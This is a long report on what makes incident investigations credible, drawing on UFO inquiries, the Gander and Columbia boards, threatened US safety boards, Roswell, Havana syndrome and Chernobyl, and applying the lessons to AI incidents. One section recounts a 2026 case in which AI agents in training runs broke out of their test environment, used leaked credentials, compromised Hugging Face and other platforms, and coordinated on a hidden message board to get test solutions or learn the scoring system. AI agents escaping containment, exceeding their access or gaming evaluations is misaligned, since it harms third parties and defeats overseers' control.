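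Condon's conclusion does not strictly contradict the chapters, since a scientist can admit that a few cases are puzzling and still doubt that more money would solve them. But someone who read only the summary would not have learned how puzzling the investigators found those cases, and Condon, who wrote the summary, had announced his inclination two years earlier.

The Air Force had arranged for the National Academy of Sciences to check the report before its release. An 11-member panel reviewed it for about two months and unanimously called it a creditable attempt to apply science to the problem. The panel endorsed the study's scope, methods and main conclusions. But it had not reinvestigated the cases, and Condon was a member of the Academy, so people who already distrusted the study had little reason to change their minds.

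The study partly succeeded in giving the Air Force the credibility of an independent investigation. It provided grounds for closing Blue Book that officials and many scientists accepted, but it did not win over people who already distrusted the Air Force. Everyone knew that the Air Force had funded the study throughout, yet the most damage came from what the study's leaders had said in private or too early in public.

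### Space agency, Pentagon and outside panel

France instead gave this work to its civil space agency, CNES, which set up a small office in Toulouse in 1977 to study UFO reports. Police officers take many of the witness statements for the office, called GEIPAN since 2005. Outside volunteers help with the fieldwork, and a committee that includes civil aviation, military and weather officials gives advice. GEIPAN has published its case files online since 2007. CNES does not defend French airspace or fly secret aircraft, so it has little to lose by admitting that it cannot explain a sighting.

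Housing an office in a civilian agency does not make its staff neutral. Jean-Jacques Velasco, who ran the French office for many years, published a book in 2004 arguing for an extraterrestrial explanation of some sightings. Americans had suspected Condon of the opposite bias. In an office this small, the head's views can matter as much as which institution houses it. GEIPAN has a good reputation abroad, but there seems to be no survey comparing the French public's trust in it with Americans' trust in AARO, so the case for housing it in a civilian agency rests more on its incentives than on measured results.

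The Pentagon houses AARO, whose director answers to the deputy secretary of defense and a senior intelligence official. This placement was a large advantage when AARO needed to find out whether witnesses had seen secret aircraft or heard about secret programs. AARO reports that all the organizations it approached gave it "full, unrestricted access," which no university would have received. That access makes AARO's findings more likely to be right, but it does little to persuade anyone who suspects the Pentagon of hiding something, because they must take a Pentagon office's word that it looked everywhere and found nothing.

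NASA instead recruited a panel of 16 outside experts in 2022, chaired by the astrophysicist David Spergel, with a budget of no more than $100,000. The panel held a public meeting in May 2023 and reported that September. It used only unclassified data, and NASA had asked it how the agency might study UAP in future, not what past witnesses had seen. The panel found no reason to conclude that existing reports had an extraterrestrial source, but it was very unlikely to find one under those terms.

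Some of the panel's members suffered online abuse during the work. On the day of the report, NASA announced that it had appointed a director of UAP research. It at first withheld the director's name, partly to protect the person from harassment, but released it within hours after people objected. Outside experts can suffer for taking part even if they have no employer to please. Both critics and admirers of an AI company could harass an investigator whose conclusions they disliked.

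### Two contested accident inquiries

On December 12, 1985, a chartered Arrow Air jet crashed after takeoff from Gander, Newfoundland, killing all 256 people aboard, 248 of them American soldiers flying home. The Canadian Aviation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, had good formal independence. Parliament had created it the year before, after a judge recommended taking accident investigation away from the transport department. In 1988 the board's members split. Five concluded that ice on the wings was the most probable cause. The other four saw little evidence of ice and thought that an onboard fire, perhaps following an explosion, had brought the plane down.

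The dissent was especially damaging because a caller claiming to speak for Islamic Jihad had taken responsibility within hours of the crash. The government asked Willard Estey, a retired Supreme Court judge, to review the record. He found that it supported neither the ice theory nor the explosion theory, and advised against a new investigation. Parliament replaced the board with the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, which took over in 1990. Gander was not the only reason for the change, which also made a single agency responsible for investigating marine, rail and pipeline accidents as well as aviation accidents.

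The Gander investigation had no obvious failure of independence, since nobody had to take orders from an airline or a minister. But the members were arguing over evidence that could not settle the matter, because the cockpit voice recorder had captured nothing useful and the old flight data recorder had tracked only a few measurements. Because the board was independent, the four dissenters could publish their doubts, which an internal inquiry might have played down, but independence could not supply the missing data. An AI board whose members received partial logs could face the same problem.

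The inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* began with much less independence and ended with a widely respected report. *Columbia* broke up on February 1, 2003, killing its seven astronauts. NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, activated an investigation board the same day, under a plan NASA had written after the *Challenger* disaster. Retired Admiral Harold Gehman chaired the board, and most of its first members were military officers and federal officials. Under its original charter, it would have relied heavily on NASA's staff and reported to O'Keefe. Members of Congress protested that NASA was about to investigate itself.

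O'Keefe rewrote the charter within weeks. The board could now run any tests and inquiries it chose, and it hired its own staff. It also took on more outside members, including a Nobel laureate in physics and the former astronaut Sally Ride. Some managers who had made decisions about the flight were on the teams supporting the inquiry, and Gehman pressed NASA to remove them. NASA still paid for the work, including the civilian members' salaries.

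The board used its new powers. Shuttle managers had doubted that a piece of insulating foam could do fatal damage, so the board had engineers fire foam at a wing panel at more than 500 miles an hour. The foam punched a hole about 16 inches across. The board then looked beyond the physical cause and concluded that NASA's organizational culture had "as much to do with this accident as the foam." NASA had appointed and paid the board, yet the board reached a conclusion that was very unwelcome to the agency, and NASA accepted its recommendations. This outcome is much easier to explain if investigators need the freedom to choose their own questions and test the answers than if money and appointment alone determine what they find.

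### A statute is not enough

A charter lasts only as long as the person who signed it is willing to honor it, which is one reason to put an investigator's independence into law. But the experience of two American boards since 2025 shows that a law may also fail to protect that independence.

Democracy Forward, the legal group that represents Alvin Brown, says the Trump administration removed him as vice chair of the NTSB on May 6, 2025, though his term ran through 2026. Under the 1974 law that made the agency independent, the president may remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." Brown sued, and according to Fortune (2025), the administration asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that this protection was unconstitutional. Brown also added a claim of racial discrimination.

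A second member, Republican Todd Inman, lost his seat in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that he denied the White House's allegations against him and called his dismissal "a political hit job." That left three members on the five-seat board, though the Senate had just confirmed a fourth, American Airlines executive John DeLeeuw. Brown has since asked a court to rule that DeLeeuw is unlawfully occupying Brown's seat.

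On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court weakened both men's legal position by overturning a 90-year-old precedent that had let Congress protect members of certain independent agencies from being fired at will, as CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling* reports. That case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, a regulator. The NTSB only investigates and advises, so its members might still argue that the ruling does not apply to them, but the Court has shown little interest in making exceptions. In October it declined to hear a fired labor board member's appeal, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter*. As of early May, the judge in Brown's case had put some claims on hold and had not yet ruled on the discrimination claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fired Black Board Members Push for Constitutional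 Accountability*.

There is no sign that these dismissals changed the cause the NTSB gave for any accident, and its chair kept criticizing the House aviation bill after Brown's removal. The subtler danger is that a member who knows the president can fire anyone on the board may soften a sentence about a federal agency. METR admitted that its hopes of future access had influenced its drafting in a similar way.

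The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents much as the NTSB investigates crashes, began work in 1998 and has fewer than 50 employees. In its *Budget Request FY 2027*, the board had to present the president's proposal to give it no funding. *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster* (Sherwood, 2026) counts this as President Trump's sixth attempt to defund the agency. The White House budget office told Sherwood that the board is "an unconstitutional independent agency" and that it duplicates the work of the environmental and workplace safety regulators. The board's staff reply that no other federal agency investigates chemical disasters.

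On May 26, 2026, a 900,000-gallon tank of caustic liquid ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. The board's investigations usually take six to 18 months, but its funding was then certain only until the end of September, about four months after the rupture.

Congress has rejected every proposal to close the board. It approved $14 million for 2026, and the House Appropriations Committee has proposed the same amount for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026). Congress had not passed a full-year budget when the fiscal year began in October, so a stopgap law continues funding until December 11, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*.

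An administration can also weaken a board without a budget vote, by leaving its seats empty. Three of the Chemical Safety Board's five seats are empty, which leaves it without a quorum, and the terms of its last two members expire in February 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. If nobody fills the seats, the agency could have a budget and a staff of investigators but no board. Anyone drafting a law for an AI board would do well to let members stay on until their successors arrive and to fund investigations for more than a year at a time. These measures would not stop a determined president and Congress, but together they would make it harder to weaken the board through neglect.

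### What experiments have found

People say they want outsiders to investigate. In a Cato Institute survey, 79% of Americans preferred that an outside agency take over when a police officer was suspected of a crime. *ASU survey finds majority favor creating independent agency to examine police shootings* (ASU News, 2022) reports that only 36% of respondents in Arizona had confidence in a police department's investigation of a shooting by one of its own officers. Such polls measure what people prefer in principle and do not show whether people believe a particular finding more readily because an outsider reached it.

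Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Does civilian oversight impact police legitimacy?*, tested this with 2,503 American adults. Each read about an officer who had sworn at someone, used a taser or fired a gun while serving a warrant. The police chief announced that an internal investigation had found the officer's conduct appropriate or inappropriate. Two-thirds also read that a civilian review board had done its own investigation and either agreed or disagreed with the chief. Participants then rated, on a five-point scale, how much they trusted that the allegations had been investigated fairly.

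Adding the civilian board raised the average rating by 0.03 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error rules out an average gain of much more than a tenth of a point. When the board agreed with the chief, trust in the chief did not rise significantly. When it disagreed, trust in the chief fell by 0.35 points if the chief had cleared the officer and by 0.41 if the chief had not. Disagreement also lowered trust in the board.

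The findings mattered more than who had investigated. When the chief and the board disagreed, most Democrats sided with whichever had found misconduct, and most Republicans with whichever had not. But the board did make the process seem fairer to people who strongly disliked the police. They are the people an oversight board most needs to persuade, and averaging over everyone obscures the effect on them.

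The experiment doesn't cleanly test independence, because Schiff and colleagues added a second investigator instead of attributing the same finding to different investigators. Participants also learned about the board's work in a single sentence and weren't told who had appointed the board or what it had been able to see. A fall in trust may also be the correct response, since people ought to trust a chief less when an independent board finds that the chief wrongly cleared an officer.

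A medical experiment came closer to isolating the effect of money. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012, sent American physicians summaries of invented drug trials that randomly listed a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no one as the funder. The 269 physicians who replied rated trials as less rigorous when a company had paid. The odds that they would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high with company funding as with NIH funding, even for well-designed trials. Physicians are trained to look for such conflicts, though, and the general public may care less or not notice.

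Neither experiment involved AI, and nobody appears to have published one that varies who investigated an AI incident. The results do not apply directly to AI investigations, because most people have a settled opinion of the police and fewer have one about METR or the NTSB. The investigator's name might therefore affect people more, or it might mean nothing to them.

### The part that matters most

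Of the five parts of independence, access to evidence appears the most important in these cases, followed closely by scope. NASA chose and paid for both the *Columbia* board and the UAP panel, but only the *Columbia* board could test whatever it liked, and only it answered the public's question. At Gander, the members had secure legal independence but poor evidence, and they could not settle the cause. Who pays seems to matter less to what investigators find, provided that they can pursue any question, although the physicians' reactions suggest that it can make people somewhat less likely to believe the findings.

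AARO has excellent access but has not earned much trust, and outsiders cannot see what it saw. Access probably makes an inquiry more credible only when someone without a stake in the result has it and can publish what they find. Who appoints the investigators also matters more than the *Columbia* case implies, since O'Keefe chose to give up some control and another administrator might not have. The Condon study illustrates the risk of choosing a leader who has already announced a view, then letting that person write the summary alone.

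We cannot separate these influences using four or five historical cases, because the inquiries differed in many ways at once. To measure credibility, researchers could give several thousand people the same realistic report on an AI incident and randomly vary who appointed the investigators, who paid them, whether they could see all the logs and whether the company could redact the text. The researchers would need to recruit many people who distrust AI companies or the government, and to include findings that clear the company as well as findings that blame it. To measure accuracy, they could stage an AI incident whose cause they know, give it to several teams with different levels of access and different limits on their questions, and count how many find the cause. This experiment would take a few weeks and some computing time with an AI system, though it was not possible with UFOs or crashed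 airliners.

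## What happens when official explanations change or conflict?

A staged experiment would end with one report from each team, but a real investigation often produces several, and they may disagree. New logs turn up, or a test fails to reproduce what everyone had assumed. Investigators should then change their explanation, but people who already distrust them can see the change as a sign of lying. Judging by the cases that follow, people seem to care less about how much the explanation changed than about whether officials knew the first one was wrong when they gave it, and who made them correct it.

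### Roswell, 1947 to 1997

On July 8, 1947, the public information office at Roswell Army Air Field in New Mexico announced that the base had recovered a crashed "flying disc." The next day, the press reported that the commanding general of the Eighth Air Force had said the object was a weather balloon. The country was in the middle of its first wave of flying saucer reports, so an honest mistake was plausible, and the story died down for three decades.

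The Roswell story revived in 1978, when Jesse Marcel, a retired officer who had handled the debris, told the UFO researcher Stanton Friedman that he still thought it came from another world. Time's *Did Aliens Really Land?* notes that nobody had mentioned aliens until that year. Friedman interviewed other witnesses and, according to Time, concluded that there had been a cover-up. Some people later described alien bodies.

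In the early 1990s, Congressman Steven Schiff of New Mexico had trouble getting answers from the Pentagon about the Roswell incident and turned to the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The Air Force responded with its own search. The secretary of the Air Force released former personnel from any secrecy obligations, as AARO recounts, and researchers interviewed surviving participants. The *Report of Air Force Research Regarding the "Roswell Incident"*, completed in July 1994, concluded that the debris most likely came from Project Mogul, a secret attempt to detect Soviet nuclear tests with instruments carried by balloons.

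This version explained the odd debris and why the military had said so little about it. It also made the 1947 correction look worse than it was. The debris included radar reflectors that were standard weather equipment, so "weather balloon" described the objects fairly well but left out their purpose. The officers who gave that explanation may not have known the purpose. But the public got the fuller account 47 years later, only after a congressman had insisted on it.

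Secrecy doesn't explain the whole delay. According to the Air Force's second study, *The Roswell Report* (McAndrew, 1997), some Mogul records were never classified, and a 1972 order declassified those on the project's military uses. But hardly anyone was asking about Roswell in 1972.

GAO's audit, *Government Records* (1995), published that July, describes only two surviving documents from 1947 that mention the recovery. One is a unit history that calls the object a radar-tracking balloon. The other is an FBI message about a hexagonal disc hanging from a large balloon by a cable. Both support the balloon explanation. But the auditors found that someone had destroyed the base's outgoing messages from October 1946 through December 1949, and that the paperwork did not properly record who had done it, when or on what authority. The chief archivist at the records center said this was common for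 Air Force files of that period. Schiff's office put the gap in the headline of its press release, Office of Congressman Steve Schiff's *Schiff Receives, Releases Roswell Report* (1995), which said that "missing documents leave unanswered questions." The missing messages did leave questions unanswered, but their absence is not evidence that the object was a spaceship.

The Air Force had recommended that its 1994 report be its last on Roswell. But people kept asking about the reported bodies, and in June 1997 it published McAndrew's report on them. Between 1954 and 1959, the Air Force had dropped 67 test dummies from high-altitude balloons, and some had landed near Roswell. McAndrew concluded that witnesses had probably seen these dummies and the crews collecting them. He thought stories of bodies at the base hospital most likely combined a 1956 plane crash that killed 11 people with a 1959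 balloon accident that injured two pilots.

Critics immediately objected that none of this had happened in 1947. "It doesn't wash," Friedman told Leiby in *Dummies Tell No Tales*. He also pointed out that the dummies were as big as pilots, while the supposed aliens were small. According to a statement on The Black Vault, a website about government secrecy, he said a retired colonel who had worked on the dummy program and is pictured in the report had told him the explanation didn't fit.

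Gildenberg and Thomas (1998), in *Case Closed*, reply that the longer gap is the four decades most witnesses waited before speaking. Gildenberg is not neutral, since he steered the balloons that carried the dummies and contributed to the report. But he and Thomas have a good example in Glenn Dennis, a mortician who told of an alien autopsy that he dated to 1947. Dennis described a pediatrician and a tall, red-haired colonel at the base hospital. The likely pediatrician served there from 1951 to 1953, and the only colonel who fits arrived in 1954. Dennis seems to have merged memories from different years, although researchers searching a decade of personnel files have a fair chance of finding a match. Gildenberg and Thomas acknowledge that their evidence is not conclusive.

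The Air Force offered a speculative explanation for the reported bodies and put "Case Closed" on the cover, although McAndrew's own conclusions say "probably" and "most likely." It would have done better to say that it had found no record of bodies in 1947 and could not tell what people were remembering 40 years later. The weak account of the bodies drew attention away from the much stronger account of the balloon. The presentation did not help either. According to a transcript in *AARO learning lessons*, the officer who gave the briefing was confident that this would be "the final word," but Gildenberg and Thomas say that the officer saw the material only the night before and that McAndrew was not there.

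Some UFO researchers agreed with the Air Force. Kent Jeffrey, who collected more than 20,000 signatures against secrecy about Roswell, had concluded by the day of the briefing that no UFO had crashed there. But even some people who doubted the alien stories distrusted the Air Force. The journalist Daniel Schorr did not believe in UFOs, but he said in *To Some, Aliens Are More Credible Than Government* that he was not surprised others found aliens more believable than officials. He recalled that in 1960 President Eisenhower called a downed spy plane a weather plane until the Soviets produced its pilot.

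### Secret aircraft and false explanations

That spy plane, the U-2, had also caused UFO reports at home. It began test flights in 1955 at more than 60,000 feet, far above airliners, and its silver body could look fiery at sunrise and sunset. According to *A Die-Hard Issue* (Haines, 1997), a history published in the CIA's own journal, investigators from the Air Force's Project Blue Book checked reports with the U-2 staff in Washington, then told the public that the sightings had natural causes, such as ice crystals or temperature inversions. Haines thinks the deception was perhaps justified but says it fed later theories of a cover-up.

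The CIA also kept secret the Robertson Panel's 1953 advice to debunk UFOs. After a former head of Blue Book revealed in 1956 that the panel existed, the CIA prepared a version of the panel's report that removed every reference to the agency, so readers could not tell from it who had sponsored the panel. By contrast, METR's statement on the redactions in its OpenAI report at least gave readers some idea of how much the cuts mattered.

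Haines also relays an estimate that secret reconnaissance flights accounted for more than half of all UFO reports from the late 1950s through the 1960s. *U2s, UFOs and Operation Blue Book*, by Pendlow and Welzenbach, gives the same figure. In *Claim*, forum user NorCal Dave traced it to the recollections of two former program officials, one of whom had confirmed it to Haines by telephone in 1994. Nobody seems to have published a count of sightings matched to flights.

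The CIA's figure for UFO reports caused by the U-2 is probably far too high. Blue Book received about 316 reports in the six months before the U-2 began flying and about 326 in the six months after. Robert Friend, who ran the project from about 1958 to 1963, called the claim untrue and could not recall any report caused by a U-2. The CIA repeated the claim on Twitter in 2014, writing "It was us." David, in *CIA About UFOs of the 1950s and '60s*, quotes a prominent skeptic and a UFO researcher who both reject it.

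An admission of past deception needs as much checking as the original story. Some UFO sightings surely were spy planes, but the CIA attributed half of them to spy planes without evidence, which gave critics good reason to doubt its new account too.

### Swamp gas

An explanation can also do harm by coming too soon. In March 1966, dozens of people near Dexter and Hillsdale, Michigan, reported strange lights over marshy ground. The astronomer J. Allen Hynek, scientific adviser to the Air Force's Project Blue Book, went to investigate. Within days, he suggested at a press conference in Detroit that burning marsh gas might have produced the lights. He said that he could not prove it and was not explaining UFOs in general, but newspapers reported that the Air Force blamed swamp gas, and the phrase became a lasting joke about official excuses.

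About three weeks later, Gallup asked Americans what they thought flying saucers were, and 3% said swamp gas. The question was about flying saucers in general, so the poll doesn't show how many people accepted the explanation for the Michigan sightings. Swamp gas may have caused some of the lights, but Hynek had no measurements to support that explanation, and the witnesses felt that he was calling them fools. He could have told reporters what people had seen, where and when, and said that he did not yet know the cause.

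### Havana syndrome

In late 2016, people working at the US embassy in Cuba began to report sudden dizziness, headaches and ear pain, often after hearing a strange noise. Government employees elsewhere later described similar episodes, which officials now call anomalous health incidents. The reports eventually numbered more than 1,000.

The scientific assessments seemed to conflict from the start. In 2018, doctors at the University of Pennsylvania described 21 patients from Havana who appeared to have concussions without having hit their heads. The same year, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, concluded that the noise on several recordings was most likely crickets. In 2020, a National Academies committee found that pulsed radio waves were the most plausible explanation for the most distinctive cases. In 2024, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) compared brain scans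 of patients with those of healthy volunteers and found no significant differences. The NIH stopped the research that August, after an internal review found that some participants had felt pressured to join.

The intelligence agencies also changed their views. In January 2022, the CIA said that a worldwide campaign by a foreign power was unlikely and that medical conditions, the environment or stress could explain most cases, though about two dozen remained unresolved. Weeks later, an expert panel convened by the intelligence agencies reported that pulsed electromagnetic energy could plausibly explain some cases. In March 2023, most of the agencies judged it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible. In December 2024, a House subcommittee criticized that assessment and said it was increasingly likely that a foreign adversary was behind some of the incidents.

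In an update published in January 2025, five of the seven agencies kept their earlier view. One now saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had used a novel weapon on a small number of people, and another saw a similar chance that someone had developed such a weapon but thought it unlikely to have caused the reported cases. A year later, CNN reported that the Pentagon had been testing a device, bought in an undercover operation, that emitted pulsed radio waves. Some investigators suspected a link to the illnesses, though others were skeptical. A working device would show that such a weapon is possible, but not that anyone had used it on these patients.

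Many of these findings are compatible because they concern different questions. Someone who is ill can still have recorded a cricket, and radio waves can be a plausible cause even if no adversary used them. But many patients took "very unlikely" as a judgment on their honesty. Officials said repeatedly that the symptoms were real, yet patients had to fight for treatment, and in December 2024 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that some CIA employees had faced obstacles to getting care.

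Officials could have separated three findings from the start: whether people were ill, what could have made them ill, and whether someone had done it deliberately. They could then have revised one without seeming to withdraw the others. Investigators of an AI incident could likewise confirm that a user was harmed long before they know why the system behaved as it did.

### Two reports on Chernobyl

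A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on April 26, 1986, during a safety test. That August, Soviet experts presented their account at a meeting in Vienna. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the UN's atomic energy agency, relied on this account for its first report on the accident. The group acknowledged flaws in the reactor but put most of the emphasis on operators' errors and rule violations.

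In 1992 the group published a revised report after learning from newer Soviet studies that the reactor was more dangerous than the 1986 account had suggested. The control rods, which operators insert to stop the reaction, could briefly increase power when they first moved in. Soviet specialists had seen this effect at another plant in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous it was. Some of the supposed violations had broken no rule. For example, the first report said that the rules prohibited running the reactor for long at low power, but no such rule existed at the time.

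The group still criticized the operators for departing from the test plan and running the reactor in an unstable state, but it now gave much more weight to the reactor's design and to a poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. It identified the earlier statements that rested on wrong information and printed the new Soviet studies as annexes, so that readers could see why it had changed its mind.

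This is a good example of honestly correcting someone else's concealment. The advisers had repeated an incomplete account from Soviet officials, some of whom had known about the design problem. The delay still did serious harm. In 1987, while the public explanation centered on the staff, a Soviet court sentenced three of the plant's managers to ten years in a labor camp.

Outsiders might have noticed earlier that Soviet engineers had soon begun to modify the control rods in similar reactors. The engineers had little reason to do this if the operators were solely to blame. After an AI incident, investigators should compare what a company says went wrong with what it changes.

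### OpenAI's account in stages

OpenAI revised its account of the Hugging Face attack over five weeks. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16, 2026, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data.

| Date in 2026 | Account | What it added or corrected | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI's first statement | OpenAI's own agents were responsible, and had wanted the solutions to a test | An internal alert on July 19, after Hugging Face's disclosure |
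| Late July | An update from OpenAI | The incident had also compromised credentials on four other platforms | OpenAI's continuing investigation |
| August 5 | OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference | The agents had used a secret message board, and the trouble had begun in May | OpenAI's decision to share its findings |
| August 26 | OpenAI's technical report | A detailed chronology, including missed warnings | The end of OpenAI's main investigation |
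| August 26 | METR and Redwood Research's report | The agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring system worked | OpenAI's invitation to investigate |

This sequence reflects fairly well on OpenAI. It accepted responsibility one day after linking the attack to its agents, and it later added several embarrassing details to its account. For example, it disclosed in August that on May 13 and May 26, agents in other training runs had already used Hugging Face credentials they found on the internet. It said it had no evidence that the second episode was connected to the July attack. But Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI, so OpenAI could not have expected its role to stay secret for long.

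Some revisions were small. Based on early reports, The Decoder gave July 9 as the start of the incident, while OpenAI's technical report gives July 8. The difference may depend on what counts as the start, since agents first reached the internet on July 8 and broke further out of their test environment the next day.

The change in the reported motive matters much more, because it affects what OpenAI needs to fix, and it came from the outsiders. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, still says that agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. Both accounts could be true, if the agents first looked for solutions and later became more interested in the scoring system. But readers had to work this out for themselves. None of the ten sections in OpenAI's report is devoted to what had changed since July.

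Forlini points out that the final report did not include the agents' messages that OpenAI staff had already presented at Black Hat. It also left out the exact prompt. Outsiders later found more sites that OpenAI's agents had used, so the public could not treat the August account as a complete record of what the agents had done that summer.

The warnings from May and June make the July statement harder to judge, because some employees had seen the message board weeks before the attack yet the statement did not lead with it. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents had not yet grasped the board's importance, in which case the August correction was honest. But the public has only OpenAI's word for this, and if those leaders had understood, OpenAI was concealing something in July.

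### Speak early or wait

Psychologists have found some support for the view that investigators should say nothing until they have finished. In an experiment that Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994, people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. They first read that a closet had held paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still blamed the paint and gas when they explained the fire. They blamed these materials much less often when the correction came with evidence of another cause, such as arson.

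Silence also does harm. Hugging Face needed to know immediately which of its credentials the agents held, and other companies needed to check their own systems. If OpenAI had waited until August 26 to say anything, people would have spent five weeks guessing who was behind the attack. After its late notice about the Australian Medicare breach, OpenAI admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings.

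It is best to publish observations early and wait to publish explanations. On July 21, OpenAI had good evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which potential victims could act on. It had much weaker evidence of why the agents had done it, and could have said that it was still investigating. Hynek could likewise have described the Michigan sightings and said that he was still investigating their cause. When investigators must mention a likely cause early, for instance because other systems may have the same flaw, they should name at least one alternative and say what evidence would change their minds.

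### Rules for revising a finding

These cases suggest some working rules, but most of the evidence comes from a few famous episodes that may have become famous because officials handled them badly.

Investigators should publish dated versions of their explanations, keep the old ones available, and open each new version with a short list of changes. In the Hugging Face case, an entry for August 26 might have stated that the agents' main motive was now thought to be learning how the scoring system worked, that outside investigators had established this from about 1,300 transcripts, and that the July statement had mentioned only the search for solutions. Such an entry takes a few minutes to write and saves readers from comparing documents to find what changed.

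Investigators should state their confidence separately for each finding. The Air Force had good evidence that the Roswell debris came from a Project Mogul balloon but little evidence that the reported alien bodies were test dummies, yet it put both explanations under the same confident title. Officials sometimes fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 by showing people figures with and without a statement of uncertainty. Numerical ranges reduced trust only slightly, while vaguer verbal warnings reduced it more. The experiments used statistics such as unemployment figures, so they are only indirect evidence about incident reports.

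When investigators change an explanation, they should say why, including who found the mistake and whether anyone in the organization had known the truth earlier. If they cannot reveal the real cause, they should say they are withholding it and never invent another. Blue Book could have told witnesses that it could not discuss a sighting. Some witnesses would have become suspicious, and a foreign spy might have learned something, but nobody could later have exposed the statement as a lie.

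When investigators disagree, they should publish the dissent and the reasons for it. In their public summary on Havana syndrome, the intelligence agencies disclosed how many of them took each side but not which ones dissented, and they gave little of the evidence. Publishing dissent can prolong a dispute, as it did after the Gander crash, but hiding it only delays the dispute until the dissent leaks.

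Finally, investigators must be allowed to call a case unresolved. McAndrew might not have needed to attribute the stories of bodies to dummies if the Air Force had been willing to leave those stories unexplained. A company might abuse this freedom to avoid an embarrassing finding, so a report that calls a case unresolved should list the explanations investigators tested, the evidence they could not get, and who held it. Readers can then see whether the missing evidence includes logs that the company refused to hand over.

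## Does publishing more make people believe the findings?

Readers who learn that evidence is missing often want to see everything else, but publishing it may not stop accusations of a cover-up, even though people commonly expect it to. The US government published a history of its UFO investigations in 2024 and has been releasing the files themselves since May 2026. Neither seems to have made the public much less suspicious.

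### AARO's historical report

Congress ordered the history in the annual defense law for fiscal 2023, and AARO released the first volume in March 2024. AARO reviewed the earlier official inquiries, searched classified and unclassified archives, and interviewed about 30 people. Many of them believed that the government or its contractors had recovered alien spacecraft and were secretly copying the technology. AARO found no evidence of this.

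Besides asking officials for denials, its staff traced the programs, companies and people the interviewees had named, and tested a piece of metal that had supposedly come from a crashed spacecraft. The metal was an ordinary manufactured alloy, mostly magnesium, zinc and bismuth. One interviewee said a named officer had described touching an alien craft. The officer denied this on the record, but remembered once touching an F-117 stealth fighter.

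Outsiders can check some of these findings but not others. AARO later published a laboratory's analysis of the metal, so a skeptical metallurgist can look for mistakes in it. Nobody outside the government can repeat the search of secret programs. Company executives denied on the record that they had any alien technology, but a denial does little to persuade someone who already thinks they are lying.

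YouGov (2024) polled 1,559 adult citizens within days of the report's release. Only a third said they believed it. More than 60% thought the government was concealing information about UFOs, and 11% thought it had told the public everything it knew. In a 2021 YouGov poll, 65% thought the government had not been honest about this, and 11% thought it had told what it knew. The report therefore made no visible difference to the overall figures, although many of the people polled had probably never heard of it.

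### Errors and an omission

The most detailed criticism is The Debrief's *The Pentagon’s New UAP Report is Seriously Flawed*, by Christopher Mellon, a former senior Pentagon intelligence official who had given Navy videos of UFOs to the press. He says the report contains hundreds of errors. For example, AARO gave the wrong date for the 1947 sighting that started the flying saucer craze. It also listed the Manhattan Project among the programs that had probably caused UFO sightings, though the project built bombs and did not fly anything unusual. Mellon suspects that AARO missed half of the Project Blue Book files, because it counted 65,778 pages and a commercial archive has almost 130,000.

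Most of these mistakes, such as a date that is off by one day, are embarrassing but don't affect the main finding about hidden spacecraft. Still, they gave people who disliked the conclusion an easy reason to dismiss it. A few outside historians could have caught many of them before publication.

Mellon's more serious complaint is that AARO did not compile a required list. The law called for the list to cover any efforts by intelligence agencies to "obfuscate, manipulate public opinion, hide" or give out false information about UAP. AARO did discuss the public's perception of deception. Mellon also objects that the Pentagon briefed selected news organizations two days early and excluded those that follow the subject closely, including The Debrief.

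### The planted stories

The omission looked worse in June 2025, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that AARO had found evidence of this kind of deception. According to Semafor's summary, *Pentagon fueled UFO rumors for decades, WSJ reports* (2025), military officials had used UFO stories as cover for secret programs, and officers had misled colleagues as a hazing ritual.

According to the *Journal*, an Air Force colonel went to a bar near the Area 51 base in Nevada in the 1980s and gave the owner fake photographs of flying saucers. He later told Pentagon investigators that he did it to keep the F-117 secret. In the hazing ritual, new commanders of some highly classified programs received a picture of a supposed antigravity craft and were ordered never to mention it. Decades later, some still believed the craft was real. The defense secretary's office ordered the practice stopped in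 2023, the year before AARO published its report.

A Pentagon spokeswoman confirmed to the *Journal* that AARO had found fake materials about extraterrestrial programs. She said AARO had left them out because it had not finished investigating, and that it expected to include them in a second volume later in 2025.

Some of the *Journal*'s other claims are in dispute. It reported that an electromagnetic pulse test had shut down nuclear missiles at a base in Montana in 1967. Robert Salas, a former launch officer who has long linked the shutdown to a glowing object over the base, rejects that explanation. The newspaper also relied heavily on unnamed officials, so readers can check little of its account. Even if all of it is true, a fake picture shown to a few commanders can explain why insiders believed in a secret program, but not what a pilot saw over the Pacific.

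AARO's decision to wait was understandable but probably a mistake. The planted stories support AARO's main conclusion, because they help explain how sincere and well-placed people came to believe in a program that did not exist. AARO could have said in 2024 that it had found fake documents and was still investigating who had made them. A newspaper revealed them instead, so AARO appeared to have hidden evidence of a deception while investigating accusations of one.

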